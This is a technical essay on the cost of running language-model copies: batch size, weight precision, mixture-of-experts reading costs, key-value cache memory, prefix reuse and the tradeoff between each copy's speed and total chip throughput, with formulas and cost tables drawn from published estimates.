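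Longer inputs reduce the output further. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. The shortcut has no term for the length of a copy's context, so its result is the same whether each copy is processing a brief question or a large body of code.

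Developers can increase throughput by running a model with less precise numbers than it used in training, or by training a smaller model to imitate the large one. Epoch AI estimates an overall gain of 1.6 to 2 times from speculative decoding. These gains could offset much of the loss from lower utilisation, but not a 40-fold loss from long inputs.

The shortcut also assumes that all the training chips are available to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a developer that uses them this way has nowhere to train the next model. It guesses, very roughly, that AI companies use 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. If the training share could run 300,000 copies, the experimental share could run 100,000 and the customers' share 600,000.

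The conflict is greatest when the copies are AI researchers, because they compete for chips with the experiments they are supposed to design. Inference Magazine argues that if the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the company should run no copies at all, since a shortage of computing power for experiments already limits progress. That seems too strong, because a copy that stopped a few wasteful experiments, or made the remaining ones run faster, could save more computing power than it used. But the objection does undermine the inference that 30 million copies would produce 30 million additional researchers' worth of progress.

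A developer could also have more chips than the shortcut assumes. *Counting AGIs* assumes that a company splits its computing power equally between training and running models, so it doubles its totals for a company that stops training. Karnofsky expected human-level copies to earn money that would pay for more hardware, which could raise their number into the billions. However, the shortcut leaves out the cost of renting chips. If a developer rents its chips, running copies on all of them for as long as the training lasted costs as much in rent as the training did.

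### What a token is worth

Finnveden argued that when AI first overtakes human researchers, an average token must be worth much less than a second of a researcher's thinking. His 23 million tokens per second is far more than the number of people doing AI research, so if each token were worth a second of thinking, AI would already be doing much more research than people. The AI systems would make up the difference by thinking for longer, dividing problems into small parts, or generating many possible solutions and choosing among them.

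Reasoning models and agents now work this way. *Why we need more compute for inference* observes that an agent can easily generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it shows the user anything. If an agent uses 100,000 tokens to produce a 500-token answer, the reader sees only one token in 200, but a measure based on typing speed would count all 100,000 as finished writing.

Aschenbrenner tried to convert tokens into working time in a table that equates thousands of tokens with half an hour of a person's work, and hundreds of thousands with a week. By that conversion, GPT-5 typically spent at least a week's worth of tokens (100,000 to a million) on an hour-long software task.

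GPT-5's token use implies that matching one person on such tasks takes about 28 to 280 tokens per second, compared with 1.16 if the estimate is based on typing speed. By the GPT-5 estimate, 3 million tokens per second would match between 11,000 and 110,000 people, even if every attempt succeeded. The estimate based on typing speed gives 2.6 million people.

Companies' usage also makes a one-to-one exchange implausible. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day by assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Someone typing 52 words per minute for eight hours would produce about 33,000 tokens. Meta still employed these people while generating about 30 times as much text per employee as a typist would produce.

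*Counting AGIs* adjusts for this with a factor for capability per token. If a model needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, the chip method's estimate of 50 million human equivalents, which is based on reading speed, falls to 50,000. The essay has no measurement to base the factor on, and considers values from 1 down to 1 in 10,000.

Long reasoning also affects when human-level AI arrives. A developer can improve a model's results with a larger training run or by letting it use more tokens on each task. The first system to match people at some kind of work may therefore reason at great length. Such a system would arrive sooner, but the same chips could replace fewer workers. Davidson accepted this in his longer report on the speed of AI progress, where he expected the AI workforce to be smaller than the human one at first because each AI worker would take so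 much computation to run.

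## Working out the cost of a token

The shortcut from training compute takes as given the fraction of its arithmetic rate that a chip can use when it runs copies. That fraction depends mainly on how many copies share each reading of the weights. Erdil starts with the simplest case, in which the model fits on one chip, every token uses every weight, and contexts are so short that reading their caches takes almost no time.

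Suppose the model has *N* weights of *p* bytes each, and the chip reads *B* bytes per second from its memory. To give every copy its next token, the chip must read all the weights once, which takes *pN*/*B* seconds however many copies there are. It must also do two operations per weight for each copy. With *b* copies in the batch and an arithmetic rate of *C*, that takes 2*Nb*/*C* seconds. The chip can fetch the next weights while it calculates with the last ones, so the slower job sets the pace:

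**time per step = the larger of *pN* ÷ *B* and 2*Nb* ÷ *C***

Each step produces one token for each of the *b* copies. Dividing by *b* gives the chip time that a token uses:

**chip time per token = the larger of *pN* ÷ (*b* × *B*) and 2*N* ÷ *C***

The first term shrinks as the operator adds copies, and the second stays the same. They are equal at the break-even batch size:

**break-even *b* = *p* × *C* ÷ (2 × *B*)**

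*N* has dropped out, so in this simple case a large model and a small one reach break-even at the same number of copies.

### A 70-billion-weight model on one H100

Erdil puts an H100's memory bandwidth at 3.3 terabytes per second, its peak rate at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and its rent at $2 an hour. A model with 70 billion 8-bit (one-byte) weights takes up 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one copy takes 0.07 milliseconds, so a chip running a single copy leaves its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. The arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at 303 copies, which is the break-even point.

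| Copies in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 47 | 47 | $11.78 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 47 | 471 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 47 | 4,714 | $0.12 |
| 303 | 21 ms | 47 | 14,300 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 42 ms | 24 | 14,300 | $0.04 |

An operator who runs one copy already pays for reading all the weights. A second copy halves the cost per token without slowing the first, and further copies add almost no cost until the batch is full. A token costs 300 times as much in a batch of one as in a full batch, a larger difference than most other uncertainties in its price.

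Real chips don't reach their peak figures, and Erdil assumes they sustain at most 70% of the peak arithmetic rate and 75% of the peak bandwidth. At those rates, reading the weights takes 28 milliseconds, the lone copy costs about $16 per million tokens, and the full batch costs about 5.6 cents per million. The break-even point falls only slightly, to 283 copies, because the two reductions nearly cancel.

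Measurements support the flat start of the curve better than they support the sharp corner at 300. In *GPU-to-Grid*, Liang, Chung and colleagues (2026) used benchmark data from H100s running five models, of which the dense ones had between 8 billion and 405 billion weights. They kept the batch at eight or more because smaller batches lost a lot of throughput without making any copy faster. In larger batches, each copy slowed down gradually and total throughput rose by less and less. Part of the reason is the copies' caches. In the example above, the weights leave only 10 gigabytes for them.

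### Keeping the batch full

An empty place in the batch wastes money, since the chip reads the weights whether or not a copy is using that place. Early serving software accepted new requests only when every request in the current batch had finished. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one request generates 500 tokens and another generates 10. The second request's place then stays empty for 490 steps, so the two places produce 510 tokens when they could have produced 1,000.

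Continuous batching removes this waste by giving the places and cache memory of finished requests to queued requests after every step. A serving system called Orca introduced the method in 2022. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) describes it as the default in production software.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the gain in throughput at 1.5 to 3 times. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) cites a gain of about tenfold over an older system that waited for whole batches to finish. But the tenfold figure also includes the effect of PagedAttention, which stores caches in small blocks to waste less memory and make room for larger batches. The lower range is therefore the better guide to the effect of scheduling alone.

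New requests can also delay the copies already running, because a step that includes prefill for a long input may take several seconds. Sarathi-Serve, the system introduced in the 2024 paper, cuts long inputs into pieces and processes them alongside the ongoing output. According to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), this raised the load a server could handle by up to 5.6 times when the operator divided the model's layers among several chips.

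### Using fewer bits per weight

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, but operators can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits before running them. An H100 reads 8-bit weights twice as fast as 16-bit weights and also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. Moving from 16 to 8 bits therefore halves both terms of the cost formula and leaves break-even at about 300 copies.

Going down to 4 bits helps less, because the H100's arithmetic gets no faster. In the 70-billion-weight example, the cost of running a single copy falls from $12 to $6 per million tokens, but the cost with a full batch stays at 4 cents. The batch is now full at about 150 copies, so the saving goes to operators running few copies.

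Erdil's full model adds the time that chips spend exchanging data and the fixed delay in starting each operation, as Erdil explains in a shorter summary of the work. It then searches for the best combination of price and speed, on the assumption that customers will pay a good deal extra for faster tokens. For Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, it gives:

| Bits per weight | H100s per instance | Copies in the batch | Tokens per second, each copy | Cost per million tokens |
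|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 136 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 7 | 109 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 90 | 122 | $0.23 |

Even the 8-bit version costs about nine times the 4-cent minimum. Its seven chips produce roughly 1,500 tokens per second each, compared with 14,300 in the simple example, and the drop comes mostly from making each copy run twice as fast. According to Erdil, lower precision is most useful when it lets a model fit on a single chip or server that was previously too small for it.

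Input tokens should cost less than output tokens. Erdil estimates that the arithmetic for a million tokens of Llama 3 70B costs about $0.11 at 16 bits. At $0.70 per million output tokens, the chips are therefore doing only about a sixth of the arithmetic they can sustain. Erdil expects them to reach at least half of their attainable rate during prefill, when they process the input, so an input token would cost about a third as much as an output token.

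### Why mixture-of-experts models need more copies

A mixture-of-experts model complicates the calculation because different copies use different weights. Most of its weights belong to blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few experts in each layer for every token. If each layer has 64 experts and the model uses two, one copy uses 1/32 of the expert weights for each token.

The chance that a copy doesn't use a particular expert is 31/32. If the copies choose independently and all experts are equally popular, the chance that no copy in the batch uses it is 31/32 multiplied by itself once for each copy. Writing *s* for the number of experts divided by the number in use, Erdil gets:

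**share of expert weights read per step = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)ᵇ**

Here *b* is again the number of copies. The chip also reads the weights that all tokens share, such as those that relate a token to the earlier text, in full at every step. For *s* = 32, the formula gives:

| Copies in the batch | Share of expert weights read per step | The same, divided by the number of copies | A dense model, divided by the number of copies |
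|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.96% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten copies of a dense model do a tenth as much reading per token as one copy. Ten copies of the mixture-of-experts model do only 13% less reading per token than one, because nearly every new copy uses experts that the others weren't using. Large reductions begin once the batch uses almost all of the experts.

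By then the chip reads the whole model at every step but does arithmetic only with the active weights. This multiplies the break-even batch size by the ratio of total to active weights. DeepInfra's *How Mixture of Experts Models Changed LLM Economics* (2026), a post by a company that sells access to such models, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active. The ratio is 33, so on H100s with 8-bit weights the break-even batch is about 9,900 copies. With 300 copies, on the same peak figures as before, a million tokens would cost about 90 cents, 23 times as much as with the 70-billion-weight dense model at the same batch size. With 9,900 copies the cost would fall to 2.7 cents, below the dense model's lowest cost.

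A batch of that size requires many chips. At one byte each, 1.6 trillion weights fill 20 H100s, before counting any caches. Operators can place different experts on different chips, so that each chip reads only its own experts and applies them to tokens from every copy in the batch. Spreading 9,900 copies over 33 chips gives 300 per chip, the same load as in the dense example. The chips must send tokens to one another, but Erdil finds that the amount of data stops growing once there are more chips than active experts. Adding chips up to the number of experts therefore adds little communication, though it may add some delay.

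An operator who wants faster copies has to use smaller batches, which makes the total number of weights matter more. Epoch AI estimates this effect for GPT-4, assuming it has 1.8 trillion weights in total and needs as much arithmetic as a dense model with 275 billion. At low speeds, GPT-4 costs about as much to run as that dense model, but at high speeds it is more like a dense model with 950 billion weights. The 950 billion figure depends on a rough judgement of the relative importance of memory and communication.

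Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), two researchers at the chipmaker AMD, think that a mixture-of-experts model often costs more to run than a dense model of equal quality. In *The qs Inequality*, they estimate from two pairs of small models that the dense model needs about four to five times as many weights as the mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. If the factor is five and the experts together have 32 times as many weights as each token uses (*s* = 32), the dense model has 5/32 as many weights as the experts. Once a batch uses every expert, the mixture-of-experts model must therefore read 6.4 times as many bytes for the same number of tokens. For DeepSeek-V3 with contexts of 128,000 tokens, they calculate that the dense equivalent would have 4.5 times the throughput.

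The AMD researchers' dense equivalent is hypothetical, and its advantage depends on the batch size. The dense model does five times as much arithmetic per token, so its cost per token stops falling at about 300 copies, while the mixture-of-experts model keeps getting cheaper. On the simple formula, with *s* at 32 and peak H100 figures, the mixture-of-experts model becomes cheaper again at about 1,900 copies. It is also cheaper with five copies or fewer, when most experts stay unread. The AMD researchers' argument is strongest for long contexts, whose caches fill the memory and make batches of 1,900 hard to reach. A service with heavy traffic, short contexts and many linked chips has good reason to choose the mixture-of-experts model.

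### Measured costs at different loads

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much the request rate changes the cost on a rented server with two H100s. The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, which is dense; Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token; and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 12.9 billion of 46.7 billion and occupied both chips. Patil ran each model at 16 and 8 bits and at seven rates between 1 and 200 requests per second, for 42 runs in all.

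Each request had 512 random tokens of input and 256 tokens of output. Patil discarded 100 requests per run as a warm-up and measured the next 500. The software used continuous batching, but Patil switched off speculative decoding and the reuse of caches between requests. A chip cost $6.98 an hour, about three and a half times Erdil's rent. For Llama at 16 bits, the results were:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
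|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 s |
| 5 | $1.54 | 0.04 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 s |
| 200 | $0.31 | 3.7 s |

The cost fell 24-fold from the lowest rate to the highest. Across the six combinations of model and precision, the drop ranged from 17.5-fold to 36.3-fold. When Patil repeated the runs for the 8-bit Llama at four of the rates, the cost varied by only about 0.3%.

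Even at its busiest, the server produced only 6,238 output tokens per second, while the simple formula gives a maximum of 62,500 for an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits. It also had to process two input tokens for every output token, so it handled about 18,700 tokens per second in total, or 30% of that maximum. Reading caches, running below peak speed and software overheads could account for the remaining gap, but the study doesn't separate them.

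The cheapest operating points also made users wait, so Patil required 99% of responses to begin within 300 milliseconds and 99% to average no more than 50 milliseconds per token after that. Meeting these limits raised the minimum cost by 13% to 91%. Mixtral at 16 bits had the largest increase, from $0.87 to $1.67, because it could accept only 10 requests per second.

Patil also tested the effect of precision. On the H100s, 8-bit weights raised peak throughput by 31% for Llama, 69% for Mixtral and 74% for Qwen. This fits the formula, since mixture-of-experts models spend more of their time reading weights. Patil then repeated much of the work on A100s, an older Nvidia chip that has no fast circuits for this 8-bit format. On the A100s, 8-bit weights made Qwen 27% cheaper at full load but made Llama 17% more expensive. Rounding the weights still saved reading time, but for Llama, a dense model,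 the extra work of handling the format evidently outweighed that saving.

Patil concludes from the same data that active weights, more than total weights, appear to determine the cost at full load. The evidence for this is weak. At 8 bits on the H100, Qwen cost $0.21 per million tokens, 12% less than Llama at $0.24. If active weights alone determined the cost, Llama would have cost 2.7 times as much as Qwen. At 16 bits, Qwen cost 17% more than Llama, which suggests that its 27 billion inactive weights still added substantially to the cost.

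### Why a lightly used model stays expensive

At one request per second, the 16-bit versions of Llama and Qwen both cost $7.60 per million tokens, although they are very different models. Each ran on one chip, rented for $6.98 an hour, and answered every request it received, producing about 255 output tokens per second. Mixtral cost $15.25 because it occupied two chips. When demand is this low, the cost per token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens users request in an hour, so the model's design and the chip's speed matter little.

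For the same reason, better hardware and software do little to reduce the cost of tokens on a lightly loaded server. Using 8-bit weights lowered Qwen's cost at full load from $0.36 to $0.21 per million tokens but saved almost nothing at one request per second, so the cost at the lower load went from 21 times the full-load cost to 36 times. A slower chip can even be cheaper at low load. At one request per second, Llama's tokens cost about $4 per million on the A100s, which cost $3.67 an hour. That was roughly half the H100's figure, although the H100 was slightly cheaper at full load.

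How far the cost fell between light and full load depended on the test conditions. With SGLang, another program for serving models, Llama's cost fell only 12-fold, because peak throughput was lower. When requests varied in length, the cost fell further, by 39-fold for Llama and 48-fold for Qwen, both at 8 bits. More irregular arrivals changed the cost by less than 1% in the one configuration that Patil tested. The cost fell steeply with load in every case because the rent is fixed.

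An operator can easily miss the problem. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time the chip is running any program at all, so a chip serving one copy can look almost fully busy. Patil also surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that they either ask the user to guess the utilisation or assume it is high. At 10 requests per second, a calculator that assumed full load would still have underestimated Llama's cost by a factor of 2.5.

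A private server also compares less favourably with commercial services when it is not fully loaded. When Patil wrote, Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, slightly less than the cost of running Mixtral privately at one request per second. At five requests per second, that cost fell to $3.16. A commercial provider can fill its batches with requests from thousands of customers, whereas a company with its own server has only its own traffic.

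Copies can share a reading of the weights only if they use the same weights. In the earlier example, 300 copies of one 70-billion-weight model on one H100 cost 4 cents per million tokens. If the 300 copies were instead ten copies each of 30 different models of that size, they would need 30 chips, one for each model, and a million tokens would cost $1.18. A company that runs its own modified version of a model therefore loses the savings from sharing a batch with other users unless it has enough traffic to fill one alone.

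## Fitting each copy's context into memory

The cost formulas so far leave out the text that each copy is working on, and Patil's test requests had only 768 tokens each, including input and output. An agent working on a large codebase may have 100,000 tokens or more in its context. At that length, the caches can take up more memory than the weights, and their size determines how many copies a server can run.

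### What the cache holds

A language model relates each token to the earlier text through a calculation called attention, which it repeats in every layer. For each token, a layer computes two lists of numbers: a key, which works like a label, and a value, which carries the token's content. To produce the next token, the layer computes another list, called a query, and compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens. It then combines those tokens' values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software saves these intermediate results in the key-value cache.

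Each new query could match any earlier token, so in an ordinary model the chip reads a copy's entire cache for every token that the copy writes. Batching doesn't reduce this cost as it does for the weights, because each copy has its own text and therefore its own keys and values. With the caches included, the time spent reading memory becomes:

**reading time per token = (weights ÷ number of copies + cache per copy) ÷ memory bandwidth**

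As the operator adds copies, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same.

### How many contexts fit

The size of a cache follows from the model's design:

**cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × context length**

For each token, the model stores a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer. Heads are parallel versions of the attention calculation within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head size of 128. With 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. The first 2 counts the key and the value.

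Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's 8-bit weights take up 70 gigabytes, which leaves 570 for caches. At peak bandwidth and $2 per chip-hour, a full server would perform as follows:

| Context per copy | Cache per copy | Copies that fit | Tokens per second, all copies | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | 1,740 | 72,000 | $0.06 |
| 5,000 tokens | 1.6 GB | 350 | 14,300 | $0.31 |
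| 20,000 tokens | 6.6 GB | 86 | 3,600 | $1.24 |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 17 | 720 | $6.20 |

These costs exclude reading the input. In every row, the chips read nearly all of their memory at each step, which takes about 24 milliseconds. Each copy therefore writes roughly 41 tokens per second at any context length, but the number of copies sharing the server's rent varies.

In a batch of 300, about the break-even size for an H100, each copy's share of the weights is 0.23 gigabytes, as much as the cache for a fairly short context of 700 tokens. Once contexts are longer than that, the server spends most of its reading time on caches rather than weights.

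Real servers hold fewer copies because they also need memory for intermediate results and for contexts that are still growing. If the operator set aside a tenth of the total memory for these uses, the server would have room for about 310 copies with 5,000 tokens of context each, or 15 with 100,000.

A software limit can cut the number of simultaneous requests much further. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes an early version of ATOM, a program for running models on AMD's chips. When it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, it had room for only one request's cache of keys and values, so the server could handle only one request at a time. After AMD added batching, the tests went up to 512 simultaneous requests.

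### Making the cache smaller

The most common way to shrink the cache is to have attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads that compute queries but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be with 64 sets. Llama 2 13B, which doesn't share, needs 0.82 megabytes per token, two and a half times as much as Llama 3 70B, even though it has less than a fifth as many parameters. Sharing keys also limits how much the heads can differ in which parts of the text they draw on. Some designs go further and store one short list of numbers per token, then use some extra arithmetic to compute each head's keys and values from it.

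Operators can also store each number with fewer bits, at some risk to accuracy, or delete entries that seem unimportant. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) surveys several deletion methods, which estimate a token's importance from signs such as how much attention it has received so far. To measure importance properly, the software would have to compare the model's output with and without the token, which usually takes too long while a user is waiting. A deleted entry may also matter later, when the user asks a new question about the same document.

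The Chinese company DeepSeek built compression into its V4 models from the start. Some layers merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one, while others merge every 128. All of them keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text tends to matter most and merging loses detail. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 10% as much cache as the company's earlier V3.2 model, and the smaller V4 Flash needs 7%. The figure is about 2% when compared with a 16-bit cache that has 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, as in Llama 3 70B. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes in Llama's format, so the eight-chip server could hold one context of that length, compared with more than 80 if each took 2% of the space.

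*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, gives a cache size of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4 Flash's. Only four of the model's 40 layers create a long-range cache, and the others reuse one of those four caches or use only recent text. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the last stores one per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, made up of 640 four-bit numbers and about 36 bytes of scaling factors, so 2.5 entries take 890 bytes. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 89 megabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the latest text, compared with 33 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B.

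These are DeepSeek's own figures, and the memory figures are easier to verify than the quality figures. V4's ability to find details in its context is stable up to 128,000 tokens and then visibly declines, although the tests don't show how much of that decline comes from compression. For V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek found no systematic loss of ability but warns that the model's shortcuts could still cause errors in untested cases.

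### Reading less of it, and storing it elsewhere

Sparse attention reduces how much data the model reads, but not how much it stores. In V4 Pro's four-to-one layers, a million tokens become 250,000 entries, and the model picks 1,024 of them for each new token. A small component called an indexer chooses them by scoring all 250,000, using short keys that are quick to read. If the indexer leaves out a relevant entry, the layer can't use that part of the text for that token.

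Paged memory wastes less space. A simple server reserves one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest text a copy might reach. If it reserved space for 100,000 tokens for each copy of Llama 3 70B, only 17 copies would fit, even if most had used just 5,000 tokens. PagedAttention, which the serving program vLLM introduced, assigns small blocks of memory only as the text grows and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which copy. If the texts of 34 copies each grow steadily from nothing to 100,000 tokens, and the copies start at different times, the texts average 50,000 tokens and can all fit. But the operator then needs a plan for when the texts together need more memory than is available.

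Paging adds bookkeeping and suits some models better than others. V4's caches have entries of different sizes, and the software discards them at different times. The usual paging software couldn't handle this efficiently, so DeepSeek designed its own layout.

Another option is to move parts of the cache to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but much slower to reach. *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, a post by LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, reports up to three times the throughput when running V4 Flash this way on two Nvidia B200 chips, with 200,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output per request. The method relies on sparse attention, which leaves most entries unused at any one step. The layers that merge 128 tokens read all their entries at every step, so their caches stay on the chip. Llama 3 70B does this in every layer, so if its 33-gigabyte cache had to cross a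 link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, each token would take two-thirds of a second.

### Why input costs less than output

Prefill time goes mostly to arithmetic, since many input tokens share each reading of the weights. Longer inputs require more arithmetic per token, because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. For Llama 3 70B, applying the weights takes 140 billion FLOP per token. Over an input of 100,000 tokens, the comparisons add an average of about 130 billion FLOP per token.

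If the eight-chip server processes this input at half the arithmetic rate that Erdil considers attainable, the work takes about five seconds and costs 2 cents, or $0.21 per million tokens. Generating output with the same context costs $6.20 per million tokens, 29 times as much. But a 1,000-token answer costs only 0.6 cents, so the input accounts for more than three-quarters of the total cost.

Developers can further reduce the compute needed for prefill. V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion weights for each token it generates but only 8 billion for each input token. The second half of its layers takes long-range keys and values directly from the output of the first half, so most input tokens can skip the second half.

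Operators often run prefill and decoding on separate chips so that a long input doesn't delay copies that are generating text. According to Wu and Deng, the DistServe system used this separation to serve more requests within its time limits. The prefill chips must then send each finished cache to the decoding chips, which is another reason to keep the cache small.

### Reusing a stored prefix

An agent usually calls the model many times, and each call resends the whole history. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each call adds 2,000 tokens. The calls contain 2.55 million input tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. If the provider saved the cache from the previous call, it can load the old part and run prefill on only the new part, which cuts the number of tokens it processes by a factor of about 25.

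Cached entries can be reused only if the new input begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Each entry depends on everything before it, so changing a date in the first line makes all the later entries useless. For the same reason, trimming an agent's early history may save memory but require a new prefill.

The provider also has to store the cache between calls. DeepSeek keeps the compressed long-range entries on solid-state drives, for at least 72 hours with V4.1 Flash. Storing the uncompressed entries, which are used for recent text, for every token would take about eight times as much space as the compressed ones. But rebuilding them exactly in V4 Flash means processing 5,504 tokens again (the latest 128 multiplied by 43 layers). V4.1 Flash keeps these entries in the server's memory for only a few minutes. If they are no longer there, it rebuilds an approximation from the latest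 128 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that this change and the smaller long-range cache reduce the stored cache to about an eighth of the size of V4 Flash's.

Loading a large cache from storage can take more than half as long as recomputing it. At 10 gigabytes per second, Llama 3 70B's cache for 100,000 tokens takes 3.3 seconds to load, compared with about five seconds for a new prefill. V4.1 Flash's cache is much smaller, at 89 megabytes, and loads in 9 milliseconds.

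Reusing a stored prefix saves computation, but a copy still needs its full cache in memory while it generates text. Memory use falls only when several copies begin with the same text and the software lets them share the cache entries for it. If 100 copies of Llama 3 70B began with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions, separate caches of that text would take 328 gigabytes, while a shared cache would take 3.3 gigabytes.

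Price lists reflect both prefill and reuse. Soon after V4 Pro's release, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, $1.74 per million input tokens, and $0.14 per million input tokens that it could load from a stored prefix. At those prices, the input for the agent's 50 calls would cost $4.44 without reuse and $0.52 with it. Two-thirds of the $0.52 is for reused text, which is discounted 92% but makes up most of the input. DeepSeek charges the same output price for long and short contexts. That would be harder for the operator of the Llama server, whose cost rises 20-fold as the context grows from 5,000 to 100,000 tokens.

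### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

Estimates about agents often use costs and speeds measured with short prompts. Shan and colleagues give a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens for V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. An agent with 100,000 tokens of input and the same output would need more than 12 times as much prefill if it couldn't reuse a stored prefix. For a model without V4's compression, the longer input would also greatly reduce the number of copies that fit in memory. The Llama server could hold about 190 copies at 9,000 tokens each but only 17 at 100,000.

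A test with long prompts can also mislead if it runs only one copy. LMSYS found that V4's writing speed fell by less than 10% as the context grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens. But the test handled a single request, so no other copies' caches were using memory or bandwidth. Although the result is good evidence that one copy stays fast, it is weak evidence about how many copies a server can hold.

Leaving input tokens out of a cost estimate can cause a larger error. Epoch AI assumed that Meta's employees use 25 input tokens for each output token. At that ratio and DeepSeek's prices, a million output tokens and their input would cost $47 if none of the input came from a stored prefix. An estimate based on the output price alone would be $3.48, less than a thirteenth of that.

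Assuming perfect reuse produces a smaller error. The bill would be $7 if all the input came from stored prefixes, but $11 if 90% did. No service reaches 100%, because every text has to be read once before it can be reused, stored caches expire, and a request may arrive at a machine that can't access the right cache.

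## Choosing how fast each copy runs

Making each copy faster reduces the chips' total throughput, sometimes substantially. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report results from InferenceX, a benchmark that the research firm runs continuously on current AI chips. In one setup, raising each copy's speed tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's throughput by a factor of 30, from about 5,900 to 200.

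Smaller batches make copies faster only up to a point. A copy of the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier cost example generates at most 47 tokens per second, even when it runs alone on an H100. To run it faster, the operator has to split the weights among several chips.

### How many chips should share a model

When chips share a dense model, each chip usually holds a slice of every layer, so ten chips can read the weights in a tenth of the time one chip would need. But each chip computes only part of a layer's result, so the chips have to combine their parts before they can continue. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, and each takes longer when more chips take part.

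Suppose that *n* chips share the model and that one chip alone would need *R* seconds to read all the weights. In Erdil's simple version, about √*n* chips take part in each exchange, and data has to travel around that group twice. If *D* is the number of layers times four exchanges times the delay of one hop between chips, then:

**time per token = 2*D* × (√*n* − 1) + *R* ÷ *n***

The first term is communication and the second is reading. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, *R* is 42 milliseconds on H100s. With 80 layers and one microsecond per hop, *D* is 0.32 milliseconds, which gives:

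| H100s sharing the model | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

The best number of chips is the one at which another chip would add as much communication time as it saves in reading time. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives *D*/√*n* = *R*/*n*², and therefore:

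**best *n* = (*R* ÷ *D*)^(2/3)**

**shortest time per token = 3 × *D*^(2/3) × *R*^(1/3) − 2*D***

For large models the last term is small, so the shortest time grows with the cube root of *R*. Memory with eight times the bandwidth cuts *R* to an eighth, which halves the time per token and doubles the top speed. (For Llama 3 70B, the full formula gives a gain of 2.4 times.) Making communication eight times faster would raise the top speed more, almost fourfold, because *D* has the larger exponent.

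The number of layers matters more than their width because every layer adds exchanges. Erdil assumes that larger dense models are somewhat deeper and infers that the shortest time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Google's measurements of its PaLM models agree well with this. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, so a model 68 times as large took eight times as long.

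The simple formula overestimates speed and underestimates cost. It implies that running at top speed costs only three times the minimum for arithmetic, which Erdil considers unrealistic because the formula leaves out limits on how much data the connections can carry. In Erdil's full model, starting a calculation and an exchange takes about 11 microseconds in total. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token, so these delays alone take 3.5 milliseconds per token, however many chips share the work.

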